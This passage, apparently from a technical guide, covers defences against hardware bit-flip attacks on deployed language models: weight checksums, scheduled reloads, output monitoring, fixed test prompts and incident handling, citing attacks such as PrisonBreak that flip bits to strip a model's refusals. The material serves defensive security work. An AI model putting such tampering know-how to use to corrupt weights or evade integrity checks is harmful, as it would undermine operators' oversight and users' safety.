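| 1 hour | Less than 0.001% | 90,000 | 180,000 |

These figures are calculated, not measured, and they exclude hashing. If the GPU has to send the weights to the host and one processor core can hash 2 GB a second, a full pass takes at least eight seconds. A check every minute would still be practical on most servers, but checking weights every time the model uses them would be impractical because most models use all their weights for every token.

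The scales of a quantized model, its remaining floating-point values and the router in a mixture of experts are worth checking more often than the rest of the model, because they make up a small part of it and one bit flip in them can do a lot of harm.

The closest published measurement covers the shared cache rather than weights. Yamamoto and Matsuura added about 100 lines of code to vLLM that hash each cached block when it is complete and check the hash every time a request reuses the block. If the hash has changed, vLLM discards the block and recomputes it. The check caught all 120 simulated flips and raised no false alarms in 3,000 requests. The server produced 13.80 tokens a second with the check and 13.69 without it, a difference Yamamoto and Matsuura attribute to chance.

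That result probably understates the overhead elsewhere. The test handled one request at a time on a machine whose processor and GPU share memory. On an ordinary server, each check would have to copy about 2.25 MiB per block to the host, and many simultaneous requests would multiply the work. A flip in the short gap between the check and the GPU reading the block can also affect one batch of requests before the next check.

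Yamamoto and Matsuura offered the code to vLLM's maintainers in April 2026, but the maintainers declined it because they did not consider the attack plausible in current deployments. Nobody has yet shown a real flip in a chosen block of the shared cache, although an attack called CacheTrap has flipped bits in the temporary cache of a single request. Their decision to decline the code was reasonable at the time, but it may be worth reconsidering because GPUThor became public four months later.

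### Reloading the weights

A deployer who cannot add checksums can reload the model from a verified file at regular intervals. This removes any changes made since the last reload, including undetected ones. Exposure follows the same formula, with $T$ as the time between reloads. At 50 requests a second, daily reloads would leave up to 4.3 million requests at risk, so daily reloading is a much weaker defence than a checksum that runs every minute.

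The reload has to read and verify the file again, because some serving programs save time by keeping a spare copy of the weights in the host's memory, and that copy could be damaged as well. Reloading repairs the weights but not the weak memory cells, so if the program puts the same weights back in the same place, an attacker can flip the same bits again. Moving the service to a different GPU at each reload makes this harder.

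The equivalent for cached state is to discard shared blocks after a fixed time and recompute them. Yamamoto and Matsuura suggest this for operators who do not want to add integrity checks. It limits how many requests one bad block can affect, but the server must repeat work the cache was meant to save.

### Watching the outputs

Output monitoring is the only one of these defences that checks what users receive. It works well against crude damage, such as a huge weight in the wrong place, which tends to make a model repeat itself or produce nonsense. A simple check for repetition will catch this. An alarm on average answer length would detect the attack by Lin, Zheng and colleagues, and a limit on output length would cap its cost.

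Output monitoring works badly against subtle changes. In the cache experiments, flips in 13 of the 16 bit positions produced text that Yamamoto and Matsuura expect to pass any filter based on answer quality. The monitor would need the original answer to detect that "Helium" has become "Oxygen".

Fixed test prompts can reveal bit flips while a model is running. The deployer records the model's raw next-token scores on a few dozen prompts when the service starts, then repeats the prompts every few minutes. With the repeatable computation described in the previous section, the scores should match exactly, so any difference is worth investigating. Without repeatable computation, ordinary variation could hide a small change. In a mixture of experts, the prompts also have to be varied enough to use every expert, because a flip in an unused expert will not affect the scores. The set should include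 some harmful requests that the model normally refuses, since attacks like *PrisonBreak* target those refusals.

Test prompts take less computation than checksums and work even if the deployer cannot read the GPU's memory directly. They are less reliable at catching flips, because rounding in later calculations can erase the effect of a very small change in one weight. They also do not check the cached state of other requests, which depends on different text.

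### When a check fails

A failed check does not prove an attack, because random memory chip faults and software bugs can also change weights. The deployer should save the damaged block before replacing it, because comparing it with the verified copy will show which bits changed.

If ECC was off, one flipped bit in a low fraction position could easily be a random fault. With ECC on, the hardware would have corrected a single flip and stopped the program after detecting two, so a block that still fails its checksum means that either at least three bits flipped together or some program wrote to the weights. Both are rare enough in normal operation that the deployer should take the machine out of service, find out who else had access to it, and review the answers it gave since the last successful check.
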